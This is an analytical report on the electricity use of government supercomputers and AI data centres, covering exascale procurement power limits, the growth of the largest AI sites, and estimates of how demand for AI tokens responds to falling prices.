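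The laboratories' contracts included the 20 MW figure before anyone built an exaflop machine. CORAL's earlier joint purchase, which produced Summit, limited the computer and its peripherals to 20 MW for at least 100 petaflops, according to a poster published by ORAU, a consortium of universities based in Oak Ridge. Planners hoped to get ten times the speed from the same power. They had not done so by 2019, as AIwire had expected in its headline "An ExaFlop Under 20 Megawatts by 2019? Not Likely".

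The department's power target for an exascale machine loosened over time. CIO reported that, in a briefing for manufacturers, the department envisioned a machine drawing 20 to 30 MW. In its 2018 request, the department still preferred that range but allowed up to 40 MW. According to The Next Platform, 40 MW was the most the three laboratories could deliver to a single machine and about the most they could afford to run. Some people had suggested as much as 80 MW.

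The laboratories' caution is understandable given the cost of electricity. At the same electricity price, 20 MW costs about $15 million a year, and the 100 MW that the 2011 projection allowed would cost about $73 million. Over five years the difference is about $290 million, nearly half the price of Frontier.

The table compares the exascale machines with the original target, using the power figures from the November 2026 TOP500 that Tom's Hardware reports.

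| Machine | Power (MW) | Compared with 20 MW | MW per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 24.61 | 23% above | 18.2 |
| El Capitan | 29.69 | 48% above | 16.4 |
| Aurora | 38.70 | 94% above | 38.2 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 15.79 | 21% below | 15.8 |

Frontier and El Capitan both use less than 20 MW per exaflop, but they exceeded the 20 MW target because the laboratories bought more than one exaflop. At one exaflop, El Capitan would draw about 16 MW. The 2018 request effectively asked for at least 1.3 exaflops of peak speed, since the laboratories judged that one exaflop would not be enough for their scientific programs. This is the most direct evidence in the procurement record that owners use efficiency gains to get more computing. JUPITER's owner, however, bought almost exactly one exaflop and stayed well under 20 MW.

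Aurora differs from the other machines because it fell short on efficiency. Argonne's original contract dated from the earlier purchase, and the department changed it in 2017 after Intel's first design. The Next Platform describes a four-year delay and massive changes to the architecture. Aurora still used less than the 40 MW that the laboratories treated as their limit for the other machines.

If we include the power used by peripherals, as the earlier contract did, Frontier exceeded 20 MW by 45% instead of 23%, based on The Next Platform's figure of 29 MW.

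The buildings that house the machines are a separate limit on their power. Oak Ridge offered bidders for Discovery a choice of two locations, each able to deliver 30 MW. Frontier and its supporting equipment already use nearly that much, so a successor in either location could draw little more, however much money Congress provided. NERSC requires its next machine to do ten times the work of the current one within the power and cooling of its existing building. Both laboratories, like the buyer with a full grid connection, have to get extra computing from efficiency.

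A laboratory can raise this limit, but slowly. It has to request money for new power equipment, build it, and then wait until it buys its next machine. Laboratories usually bought machines three to four years apart, and The Next Platform expected that interval to lengthen as prices rose. Oak Ridge also invited bids to house Discovery elsewhere, where the 30 MW limit would not apply, so keeping a machine in the laboratory's own building is partly a choice.

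### Governments race too

Legislatures fund these machines to compete with other countries as well as to do science. In its 2020 budget request, the Department of Energy quoted the Council on Competitiveness, an American policy group, as arguing that a country must be able to "out-compute its rivals". In 2018 it described American leadership in supercomputing as under challenge.

LineShine is the clearest recent case of a machine with a political purpose. Shenzhen officials presented it as proof of self-reliance "across the entire stack", according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026). In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Addison Snell, who runs a firm that studies supercomputers, was less surprised by the speed than by the decision to submit the result and seek recognition. Jimmy Goodrich of the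 University of California suggested that China hoped to convince the world that American export controls on chips are useless.

LineShine's builders wanted a Chinese processor for prestige, and export controls probably kept them from getting the tools to make advanced AI chips. This helps explain why LineShine is less efficient than El Capitan. Even so, it draws only slightly more power than the limit the American laboratories set in 2018.

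LineShine may not be a good example of a machine funded by a legislature. *TOP500*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, repeats media reports that LineShine had no state funding, which let its developers submit a result without extra approvals. These reports are second-hand, and the machine is in a national supercomputing centre. If the reports are right, LineShine, the largest machine on the list, doesn't show how appropriations limit power.

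In the United States, rivalry helped justify the exascale programme to Congress, but the laboratories bought what the budget and the building allowed. The Department of Energy set the price range and power limit for Frontier and El Capitan in 2018, when no country had an exaflop machine on the TOP500 list. When LineShine took first place in June 2026, the United States had no larger machine ready. Discovery, which Oak Ridge had planned for 2027, is now due in 2028. The five months since June are too short to judge whether Congress will respond with more money, but a laboratory that loses first place can't order a replacement within the year, whereas a company with its own cash might.

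### Why did new machines nearly stop appearing in 2026?

The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, a record low "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). The combined speed of the 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months, or about 9% a year if that pace continued, compared with about 48% a year between 2010 and 2022.

In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the Top500's organisers note that five American hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They conclude that growth has "shifted toward AI factories", their term for the largest AI data centres. Most of the hyperscalers stay off the list, so it misses this growth.

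ITPro also blames a shortage of components. Hyperscalers are buying so much memory and other hardware that laboratories struggle to get it. A fixed budget also buys fewer watts when hardware prices rise, so the AI boom could slow the growth of government machines' power while speeding up the growth of AI's.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Large machines arrive in waves, and the organisers expect the next change at the top when a new generation of systems is ready to report. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) had already found that the November 2025 list was the weakest for new machines since it began this kind of analysis in June 2024. One list isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a shortage or a gap between generations. If the shortage is the main cause, the laboratories' budgets will buy less computing until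 hardware prices fall, even after the next generation arrives.

### Who pays for the newest laboratory machines?

Since 2025 the Department of Energy has also been acquiring machines in a way that fits the fixed-budget description less well. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 and entered the Top500 list at No. 14, comes from a partnership with the chip maker AMD. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for an hour) will go to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. AMD can use the rest, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). AMD receives its share under the agreement and doesn't have to compete for it, as scientists do for time on Frontier.

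Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), which does not break that sum down into public and private money. When the department announced the deal in October 2025, an official said the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing. That month the department also announced a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle for machines at Argonne. The largest, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

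The rule on power still holds for these machines, but the budget now includes what a company will pay for its share of the hours, so it depends on the company's revenue and its expectations for AI as well as on Congress. This could greatly increase power use. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kW, so Solstice as announced would need about 180 MW, more than four times both LineShine's power draw and the limit that the same department's laboratories set for a single machine in 2018.

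## How fast has frontier AI's power use grown, and what limits it?

Even at 180 MW, Solstice would be a mid-sized machine by the standards of AI companies. Their largest data centres passed that size in 2024, and by November 2026 the largest had more than five times that capacity. As recently as June 2023, the fastest known AI machine was still a government one, Oak Ridge's Frontier.

### Leading AI machines from 2019 to 2025

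Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of AI models to list about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. A system counted if it used chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus and reached at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system of its day. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speed is the theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers than Linpack and was the usual choice for AI training in those years.

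The table gives growth per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | All leading systems | Company systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54× (2.35–2.74) | 2.69× (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60× (1.45–1.78) | 1.82× (1.66–2.00) |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× (1.49–1.71) | 1.50× (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.92× (1.76–2.11) | 2.06× (1.88–2.26) |
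| Performance per dollar | 1.36× (1.29–1.42) | 1.33× (1.28–1.39) |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× (1.25–1.43) | 1.27× (1.23–1.31) |
| Power | 1.95× (1.77–2.15) | 2.16× (1.98–2.35) |

Dividing annual performance growth of 2.54× by efficiency growth of 1.34× gives power growth of 1.90× a year, close to the fitted 1.95×. The same calculation on the company figures gives 2.12×, against a fitted 2.16×. This only confirms that the trends are consistent with each other. Pilz and colleagues calculate efficiency by dividing performance by power, so this check would not catch an error in the power estimates.

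Power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, rose about 1.2× a year (power growth divided by growth in the number of chips). Newer chips did more calculations per watt, but each one drew more watts. About 70% of the growth in power came from buying more chips and the rest from higher power per chip.

Most of the growth in power came from higher spending. In the same figures, hardware cost rose 1.92× a year and power 1.95×, so watts per dollar barely changed. For company systems, watts per dollar rose about 5% a year, and spending accounts for roughly 94% of the growth in power. Budgets also explained nearly all of the growth from Summit to Frontier, but the companies' budgets grew far faster.

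Performance per dollar and performance per watt improved at nearly the same rate. In the model of computing demand above, that puts the break-even price elasticity at about 0.95 for all leading systems and 0.84 for company systems. AI hardware has therefore followed the case where cost and energy fall together, rather than the case where a chip saves only electricity. The calculation leaves out buildings, and Pilz and colleagues think their hardware cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so any break-even value near 1 is consistent with these estimates.

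The leading system's power use has grown less steadily than the trend lines suggest, and it grew steeply only after companies had taken the lead. Summit, the leader in 2019, used 13 MW, and the Meta system that led in June 2024 needed 40 MW, an increase of about 25% a year. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated 300 MW, 7.5 times the power of the Meta system nine months earlier.

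The dataset lists Frontier at 40 MW, compared with 22.7 MW in the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues multiply TOP500 figures by 1.5 to convert average power during the benchmark to peak power, then add an allowance for cooling and power conversion, which was 17% for 2022.

### Companies and public laboratories in the same years

In the dataset, the leading company systems became 2.7× as fast each year, while the leading government and university systems became 1.9× as fast. If both groups had grown at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

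The comparison is observational, but the two groups bought similar generations of chips in the same years. If both gained 1.34× a year in efficiency, power grew about 2.0× a year at the leading company systems and 1.4× at the public ones. Over six years, the first rate multiplies power by 64 and the second by about eight. Assuming equal efficiency gains is cautious because the direct estimate of power growth for companies is higher, at 2.16×, while the estimates for public systems appear to lie between 1.3× and 1.4×.

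Governments and AI companies could both buy better chips, so chips can't explain the gap in their power growth. The money available to each is a more likely explanation. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, more than ten times the price of Frontier or El Capitan. Power growth therefore depends on who is buying, so we can't apply the government record's 12% a year to AI companies.

This comparison has weaknesses. Companies started from smaller systems in 2019, so some of their growth was catching up. Public owners also need machines that run 64-bit simulations well, so 16-bit speed is a poor measure of what they were trying to buy. Public AI machines grew much faster than government machines did over the long record, partly because flagship budgets tripled between Summit and Frontier, so 1.4× is probably too high as an estimate of how laboratories behave over several decades.

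Coverage is a larger worry, because the dataset contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly. They found about 43% of Meta's Nvidia H100 chips but none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so the government side of the comparison is more complete. The true gap in size is therefore probably wider than it looks. The missing company systems could also make the measured growth rate too high or too low, depending on how companies' secrecy changed over time.

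Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers and network, and by a factor for cooling and power conversion. Where they had both reported and estimated figures, the correlation was 0.97. This supports using the estimates for a trend across machines that range from under a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, but the estimate for a single machine could still be far off. All the figures are for peak power, and average use is usually only a fraction of that.

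### The largest sites in 2026

The dataset's trends stop in March 2025, when no one had publicly reported a campus above 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has since put one, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November. Amazon owns the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. It overtook Colossus 2, a site owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI that Epoch AI had put at about 946 MW in September. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

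| Site | Main user | IT power, Nov 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and others | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft | | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | | 1,632 | 2028 |

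New Carlisle has about 25 times the power of LineShine. The two figures are roughly comparable because Epoch AI counts only the power for computing hardware (IT power), excluding cooling, as the TOP500 generally does. But Epoch AI estimates the power a site could draw, not its actual use.

New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is uncertain because the gap is only 10%, and Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It infers many of its figures from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. Counting the whole facility's power would also reverse the order. For cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI by default adds 20% for hyperscalers and 40% for other owners, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 to about 1,320 MW.

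New Carlisle has the most power, but Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the world's largest data centre by computing capacity in a November report on a Huawei site. New Carlisle's chips do fewer calculations per watt, so its power record comes partly from having less efficient chips, as LineShine's did when it replaced El Capitan.

### Is AI on course for a 9 GW machine?

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to a leading system in 2030 with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power draw of 9 GW. They started from Colossus at 300 MW and in effect applied five years of growth. The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate, as the table shows.

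| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | 300 MW after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Leading government supercomputers, 1976–2026 | 1.125× | 0.5 GW |
| Leading public AI systems, 2019–2025 | 1.4× | 1.7 GW |
| All leading AI systems, 2019–2025 | 1.95× | 8.5 GW |
| Leading company systems, 2019–2025 | 2.16× | 14 GW |
| Record AI sites since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 19 GW |

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have already passed the first of these results, less than two years after the starting date. So far, the largest sites are also ahead of the 9 GW path, which gives 600 MW for June 2026, or about 800 MW by November. New Carlisle's whole facility would need about 1,240 MW, and the excess is slightly larger than the estimate's margin of error.

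Projects already under construction suggest that growth will slow. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, will have about 2.2 times the IT power that New Carlisle has now, and Epoch AI expects it to be finished in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling about every 16 months, compared with every ten months since mid-2024. The slowdown may not be real, because a larger site could still be finished in 2028. Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has begun, and companies have recently built working data centres on empty land in less than two years.

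A 9 GW site in mid-2030 would be more than three times as large as the largest one planned for mid-2028, even with Fairwater's cooling included. Nobody knows yet whether a company will try to build one. OpenAI's Stargate programme is expected to pass 9 GW by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but that total is spread across seven American sites, and only Abilene was operating in April 2026.

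### Power for all AI chips

A record site accounts for a small part of AI's total power use. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other infrastructure. With the multipliers that Pilz and colleagues use for 2025, the same chips would need about 27 GW.

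AI's total power use is growing at roughly the same pace as that of the leaders. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If the stock also became about 1.34× as efficient, its power requirement rose about 2.2×. But total power doesn't have to follow the leaders, as the TOP500 showed from 2014 to 2018, when its average power stayed flat.

Electricity use has grown much more slowly than capacity. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares estimates for all American data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used 183 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024 and projects 426 in 2030, growth of about 15% a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range for 2028 implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, whose slower growth lowers the overall rate. Mytton considers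 the reports credible but notes that they rely on indirect evidence, such as equipment shipments, and on assumptions about how hard the machines work.

Training runs have grown more slowly than the sites that host them. Using Epoch AI's model database, Poleg finds in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest known run draws over 100 MW, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 needed in 2020, which is growth of about 1.6× a year. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so the largest run may draw more. A gap between site and run is normal. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required, not counting the experiments before those runs.

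### Electricity, permits and opposition

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main limit on the growth of AI supercomputers, ahead of money and chips. They know of no industrial facility that uses several gigawatts, but they thought a 2 GW system was likely to be feasible in 2028, which fits the plans for Fairwater Wisconsin. A 9 GW system would need the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They foresee severe difficulties with permits and equipment supply at that size, and possibly local opposition.

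An owner who can't get a large enough grid connection can generate electricity on site. This avoids the wait for the grid, but generators still need permits, equipment, fuel and neighbours who will accept them. At 9 GW, the owner would have to build one of the largest power stations in the world.

Many announced projects will fail to get that far. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the giant data centres announced in 2025 would demand twice as much power as those announced in 2024. It expects developers to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This estimate is too low because it counts sites that fall short of their plans as using no power. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average,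 the total would be about 37%. Either way, adding up announcements greatly overstates future demand. Epoch AI's list is more reliable because it includes planned sites only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion.

A limit on the power available at one site need not cap a company's total. Pilz and colleagues expect companies that struggle to get enough power in one place to spread training across several campuses, and cite reports that Google did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. That is faster than the 2.3× annual growth in the largest site. Quartz (2026) reports about 7 GW of planned capacity across all Stargate sites, with a target of 10 GW.

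Government laboratories usually have to fit each new flagship supercomputer into an existing building, but an AI company that runs out of power in Texas can also build in Wisconsin. The physical limits that have kept the largest government machines to tens of megawatts therefore constrain the size of individual AI sites much more than a company's total electricity use.

### Chips and memory

Chip supply is unlikely to prevent a company from building a single 9 GW system. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the world will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, based on estimates that production could grow 1.3× to 2× a year. The projected system would use two million chips, or 1% to 27% of that total. A share near 27% would be a serious problem, because several companies would want a machine this large and all of them also need chips to serve users.

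Chip supply matters more for AI's total power. When buyers take every chip manufacturers can make, total power depends on how many chips are made and how much power each one draws. If production grows 1.3× to 2× a year and the power per chip keeps rising 1.2× a year, the power needed by each year's new chips will grow about 1.6× to 2.4× a year. A more efficient chip that draws the same power would give buyers more computing without saving electricity, as it would at a site with a full grid connection.

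Memory is a separate bottleneck. Some AI work depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how quickly it calculates. Nvidia's H20 has only a seventh of the H100's computing power, but it matches the H100 on certain inference tasks because the H20's memory is fast. A shortage of memory could therefore hold back AI services even if processors were plentiful.

### Do operators fill the megawatts or save them?

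Growth in power use alone doesn't show whether operators short of electricity use better chips to do more computing on the same megawatts. OpenAI is the closest we have to a direct test. Its power tripled each year while its computing grew about fourfold, so it got roughly a third more computing from each megawatt every year. It used this gain to add computing beyond what the extra power provided, without visibly slowing its purchases of power. But we can't observe how much power it would have sought with worse chips.

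The owner of the two Colossus sites also used more efficient hardware to increase computing rather than to save power. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had the computing capacity of about 200,000 H100 chips and 278 MW of IT power, or 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 at 946 MW, or about 0.86 kW each. At that rate, the company could have matched the first site's computing capacity with about 170 MW. Instead, it built a site expected to have 3.4 times the power and 5.5 times the computing capacity.

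These efficiency figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power capacity and the energy efficiency of their chips. The faster growth of record computing than of record power therefore partly reflects its assumptions about chips. The OpenAI estimate may have the same weakness, since Epoch AI adjusted for better hardware when it converted power to computing.

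A clean test would be an existing site whose owner replaces old chips while the grid connection stays the same. Recent data include few such cases because most large AI sites opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which held the power record in August 2024 at 237 MW, had the computing capacity of about 80,000 H100 chips both then and in May 2026. Much better chips came onto the market in between, but Google seems to have installed them elsewhere. Epoch AI could have missed a replacement that left no trace in permits or satellite images.

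For now, better chips affect electricity use mainly through new sites. Government laboratories provide clearer evidence about existing sites, because they replace whole machines within the same buildings. If AI equipment lasts three to seven years, the first large AI sites will need new chips between 2027 and 2031, and their owners will then have to decide whether to keep using all the power their grid connections can supply.

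## How strongly does AI demand respond to cheaper computing?

Recent AI hardware has become cheaper and more energy-efficient at nearly the same rate. For buyers who can get all the power they want, better chips therefore raise electricity use only if the price elasticity of demand is above roughly 1. Nobody has measured that elasticity for AI computing as a whole. Existing measurements cover tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that sellers usually charge for. Cheaper chips may not lower token prices, and lower token prices may not lead to more computing.

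### From a better chip to a cheaper token

A chip that halves the cost of a calculation makes each token cheaper to produce, but the company selling the tokens decides whether to pass on the saving. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Some of these models are open, meaning that any company with enough chips can host them, while the creators of closed models control who sells them. In a given week, sellers changed the price of an open model 5.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a closed one. Weighted by usage, the figures are 10.5% and 0.9%. Most closed models never change from their launch price, and their successors often cost about the same.

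The rebound is weaker if the seller keeps part of the saving. If a new chip cuts the cost and energy of a token fourfold but the seller only halves the price, the break-even elasticity is 2 instead of 1. The seller may, however, spend the extra profit on its own computing.

Prices can also fall further than costs. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by about 80% and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving systems, while cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on its prices. OpenAI reports that work on low-level chip software helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Other improvements may have added to that saving, but 20% is much less than Luna's price cut. On 21 August OpenAI also lowered the price of the largest model,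 Sol, by 20% for input and a third for output, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as promotional pricing. When a price cut comes out of the seller's margin, energy per token stays the same, and any increase in use adds to electricity demand.

Even if tokens get cheaper, each answer may use more of them. Reasoning models may work for longer before they answer, and software agents call a model many times to finish one job. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which makes each use more expensive. Epoch AI partly agrees, but replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so the extra expense may not last.

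Buyers can also spend the saving on a better model. On OpenRouter, the average price paid barely changed in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median token came from a much more capable model, whose score on an index of benchmark results rose from 0.30 to 0.44. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. If a better model needs more computing per token, it can use up the whole energy saving without any rise in the number of tokens. A count of tokens would then show no response from buyers, although the rebound was 100%.

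### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

The answer depends on how we compare an old model with a better new one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a scale of capability estimated from benchmark scores. If we follow each model's own price from month to month, tokens became about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. If we instead hold capability constant across models, they became about 40% cheaper a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the 40% decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price, because the average posted price rose. Six of the benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data, and leaving them out reduces the 40% estimate to about 29%, with an interval that includes no fall.

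Zhu's first version, in August 2026, also reported a result on the price of a completed task, which is closer to what buyers care about. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data do not establish it. One of the three ways of calculating the index shows a fall and two show a rise, and the uncertainty around each includes zero. The source data record each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied that number to every earlier month, so the index can't reflect a model starting to write longer answers.

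Epoch AI estimates that prices fell 13-fold a year, a different order of magnitude from the fall in Zhu's index. Its estimate tracks the lowest price for a fixed level of performance across all models and settings since 2023, while Zhu's index tracks list prices across the whole market since 2025. Both could be right, because a customer who always buys the newest flagship gets almost none of the 13-fold fall, while one who is satisfied with last year's performance could get most of it. Researchers estimating elasticity therefore need to specify which price fell.

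### Switching between hosts

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity using open models that several companies host. Each model is identical at every host, but the hosts charge different prices and change them on different days. Comparing prices and use across different models doesn't reveal the elasticity, because better models are both more expensive and more popular.

The data cover daily tokens for each combination of host and model, with 32,539 observations. The regression relates the logarithm of tokens to the logarithm of price, controlling for the host's speed, the delay before it starts to answer and the length of text it accepts. Holding only the date constant gives an elasticity of 0.55, but this mixes the effect of price with that of quality. Comparing hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08. The preferred estimate is 1.11, which also accounts for each host's usual popularity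 and anything that affects a model on a particular day. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

When a host cuts its price, some of the tokens it gains come from other hosts, so the estimate overstates how much total use responds to price. Suppose two hosts sell 100 tokens each and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, it now sells about 112. If 10 of the 12 extra tokens came from the other host, total use rose only from 200 to 202. The average price fell by about 5%, so the elasticity for the two hosts together is about 0.2.

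The preferred estimate is also limited because it removes anything that affects a model on a given day, including any rise in the model's total use. If every host halved its price on the same morning, customers could buy five times as many tokens and the estimate would stay at 1.11. It measures how customers divide their tokens among hosts and gives almost no information about how many tokens they want.

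Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is little room for backfire in the short run, because the elasticity they measured is barely above 1 and the elasticity for the whole market should be substantially smaller. This is sensible, since it is easier to change hosts than to find new uses for AI, but they didn't measure the market-wide elasticity. OpenRouter also sends many requests to cheap hosts automatically, so part of the response comes from its software instead of its customers. Demirer and colleagues add that the long run could be different, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

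Their study of model launches gives some evidence on total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly all its use came from the model it replaced. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to add to total use. This suggests that a low price attracts some work that nobody would otherwise have given to a model. However, the comparison covers only the 20 days before and after each launch, and total use of the marketplace was growing quickly throughout.

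### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Price cuts on two OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that the two models, Terra and Luna, were half price on its marketplace from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI's own price cuts took effect on the fourth day, so for most of that period Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less. A third model, Sol, launched on the same day as the other two and stayed at its list price, so it can serve as a control.

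The table gives the elasticity implied by each discount, calculated as the logarithm of the rise in tokens divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. The launch prices are OpenAI's, as quoted by Willison.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per million tokens, input and output | $2.50 and $15 | $1 and $6 |
| Discount from launch price, 27–29 July | 50% | 50% |
| Discount from launch price, 30 July–14 August | 60% | 90% |
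| Daily tokens, compared with 8–26 July | 5.6× | 13.8× |
| Implied elasticity at the larger discount | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Same, adjusted for Sol's growth and the smaller early discount | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Both elasticities are above 1, so customers spent more on each model after the price cut. Sol's daily tokens rose only 1.11-fold, so a general surge in demand doesn't explain the increase. But the models had been on sale for only 18 days before the discount, so many customers had presumably not tried them yet. Terra and Luna together started at 0.7% of the marketplace's tokens, which made large multiples easier to reach.

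Most of the response was probably users switching from other models. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, with 5.3 points coming from other companies' models and 1.9 from other OpenAI models. Shares can't show whether total use grew, because they always add up to 100%, but OpenRouter's other figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's token volume "nearly doubled" while its share went from 7.1% to 12.4%, so tokens on the whole marketplace rose by less than 15%. Sol, which had no discount, rose by 11%. There is little sign that the discounts increased total use, although two models that started with under 1% of tokens could hardly have changed the average price much.

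Some of the extra tokens may not have been new business for OpenAI. The half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter, so customers who had been buying Terra or Luna directly from OpenAI had a reason to switch.

When the offer ended, the price of both models on OpenRouter doubled. OpenAI's list-price cuts remained, so Luna still cost 80% less than at launch and Terra 20% less. At an elasticity of 1.1 to 1.8, use would have fallen by more than half. Instead, daily tokens over the next six days were 38% above the average during the discount. Of more than 100,000 customers who had used the models at the lower price, about 32% kept using them and 18% used them at least as much as before. In posts on X, OpenRouter credited the higher total mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

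The discount may have persuaded some firms to build products around these models and to keep buying once the products worked, which would be an early sign of a long-run response. Or use of the two new models may have been growing anyway, and the discount merely coincided with the growth. Six days of data, the last possibly incomplete, can't distinguish between these explanations.

These figures also can't show a rebound in electricity use, because a discount doesn't reduce the electricity needed per token. Customers who switched from a larger model to Luna probably used less electricity per token than before.

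### Cloud computing estimates

Estimates for ordinary cloud computing are older and based on more settled markets. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud servers in 2013, when the market was young. A more recent study they cite finds average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented servers, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. Another finds about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between regular servers and cheaper spare capacity. Hull and Sattath know of no estimate for the matrix multiplications that make up most AI work.

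The cloud estimates are lower than most of the token estimates, even though some of the cloud estimates also include switching between types of server. Demand for AI could be more price-sensitive because its uses are newer and firms are still discovering them. Alternatively, it may be easier to switch between AI models than to move a company's software between servers.

### Token prices and company spending

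Totals for whole companies avoid some of the switching problem, but they include growth unrelated to price. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450% (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). Spending therefore rose about 2.75-fold. If lower prices caused all the growth in consumption, the elasticity would be about 2.5.

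This figure depends heavily on the choice of price index. Implied elasticity equals 1 plus the logarithm of the growth in spending divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. With the same growth in spending, Zhu's 40% annual price fall gives an elasticity of 3.0, and Epoch AI's 13-fold fall gives 1.4. On OpenRouter, where the average price paid barely changed, falling prices would explain none of the growth. Firms would almost certainly have used more AI even at constant prices, because the models improved and more people learned to use them, so all the positive estimates are almost certainly too high. If the true elasticity were 1, halving the price would explain a doubling of tokens, and the other 2.75-fold growth would have happened anyway.

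Bain's analysts themselves cite reasons other than price, saying that companies feel compelled to upgrade to newer models and that agents use more tokens per request as they take on harder jobs.

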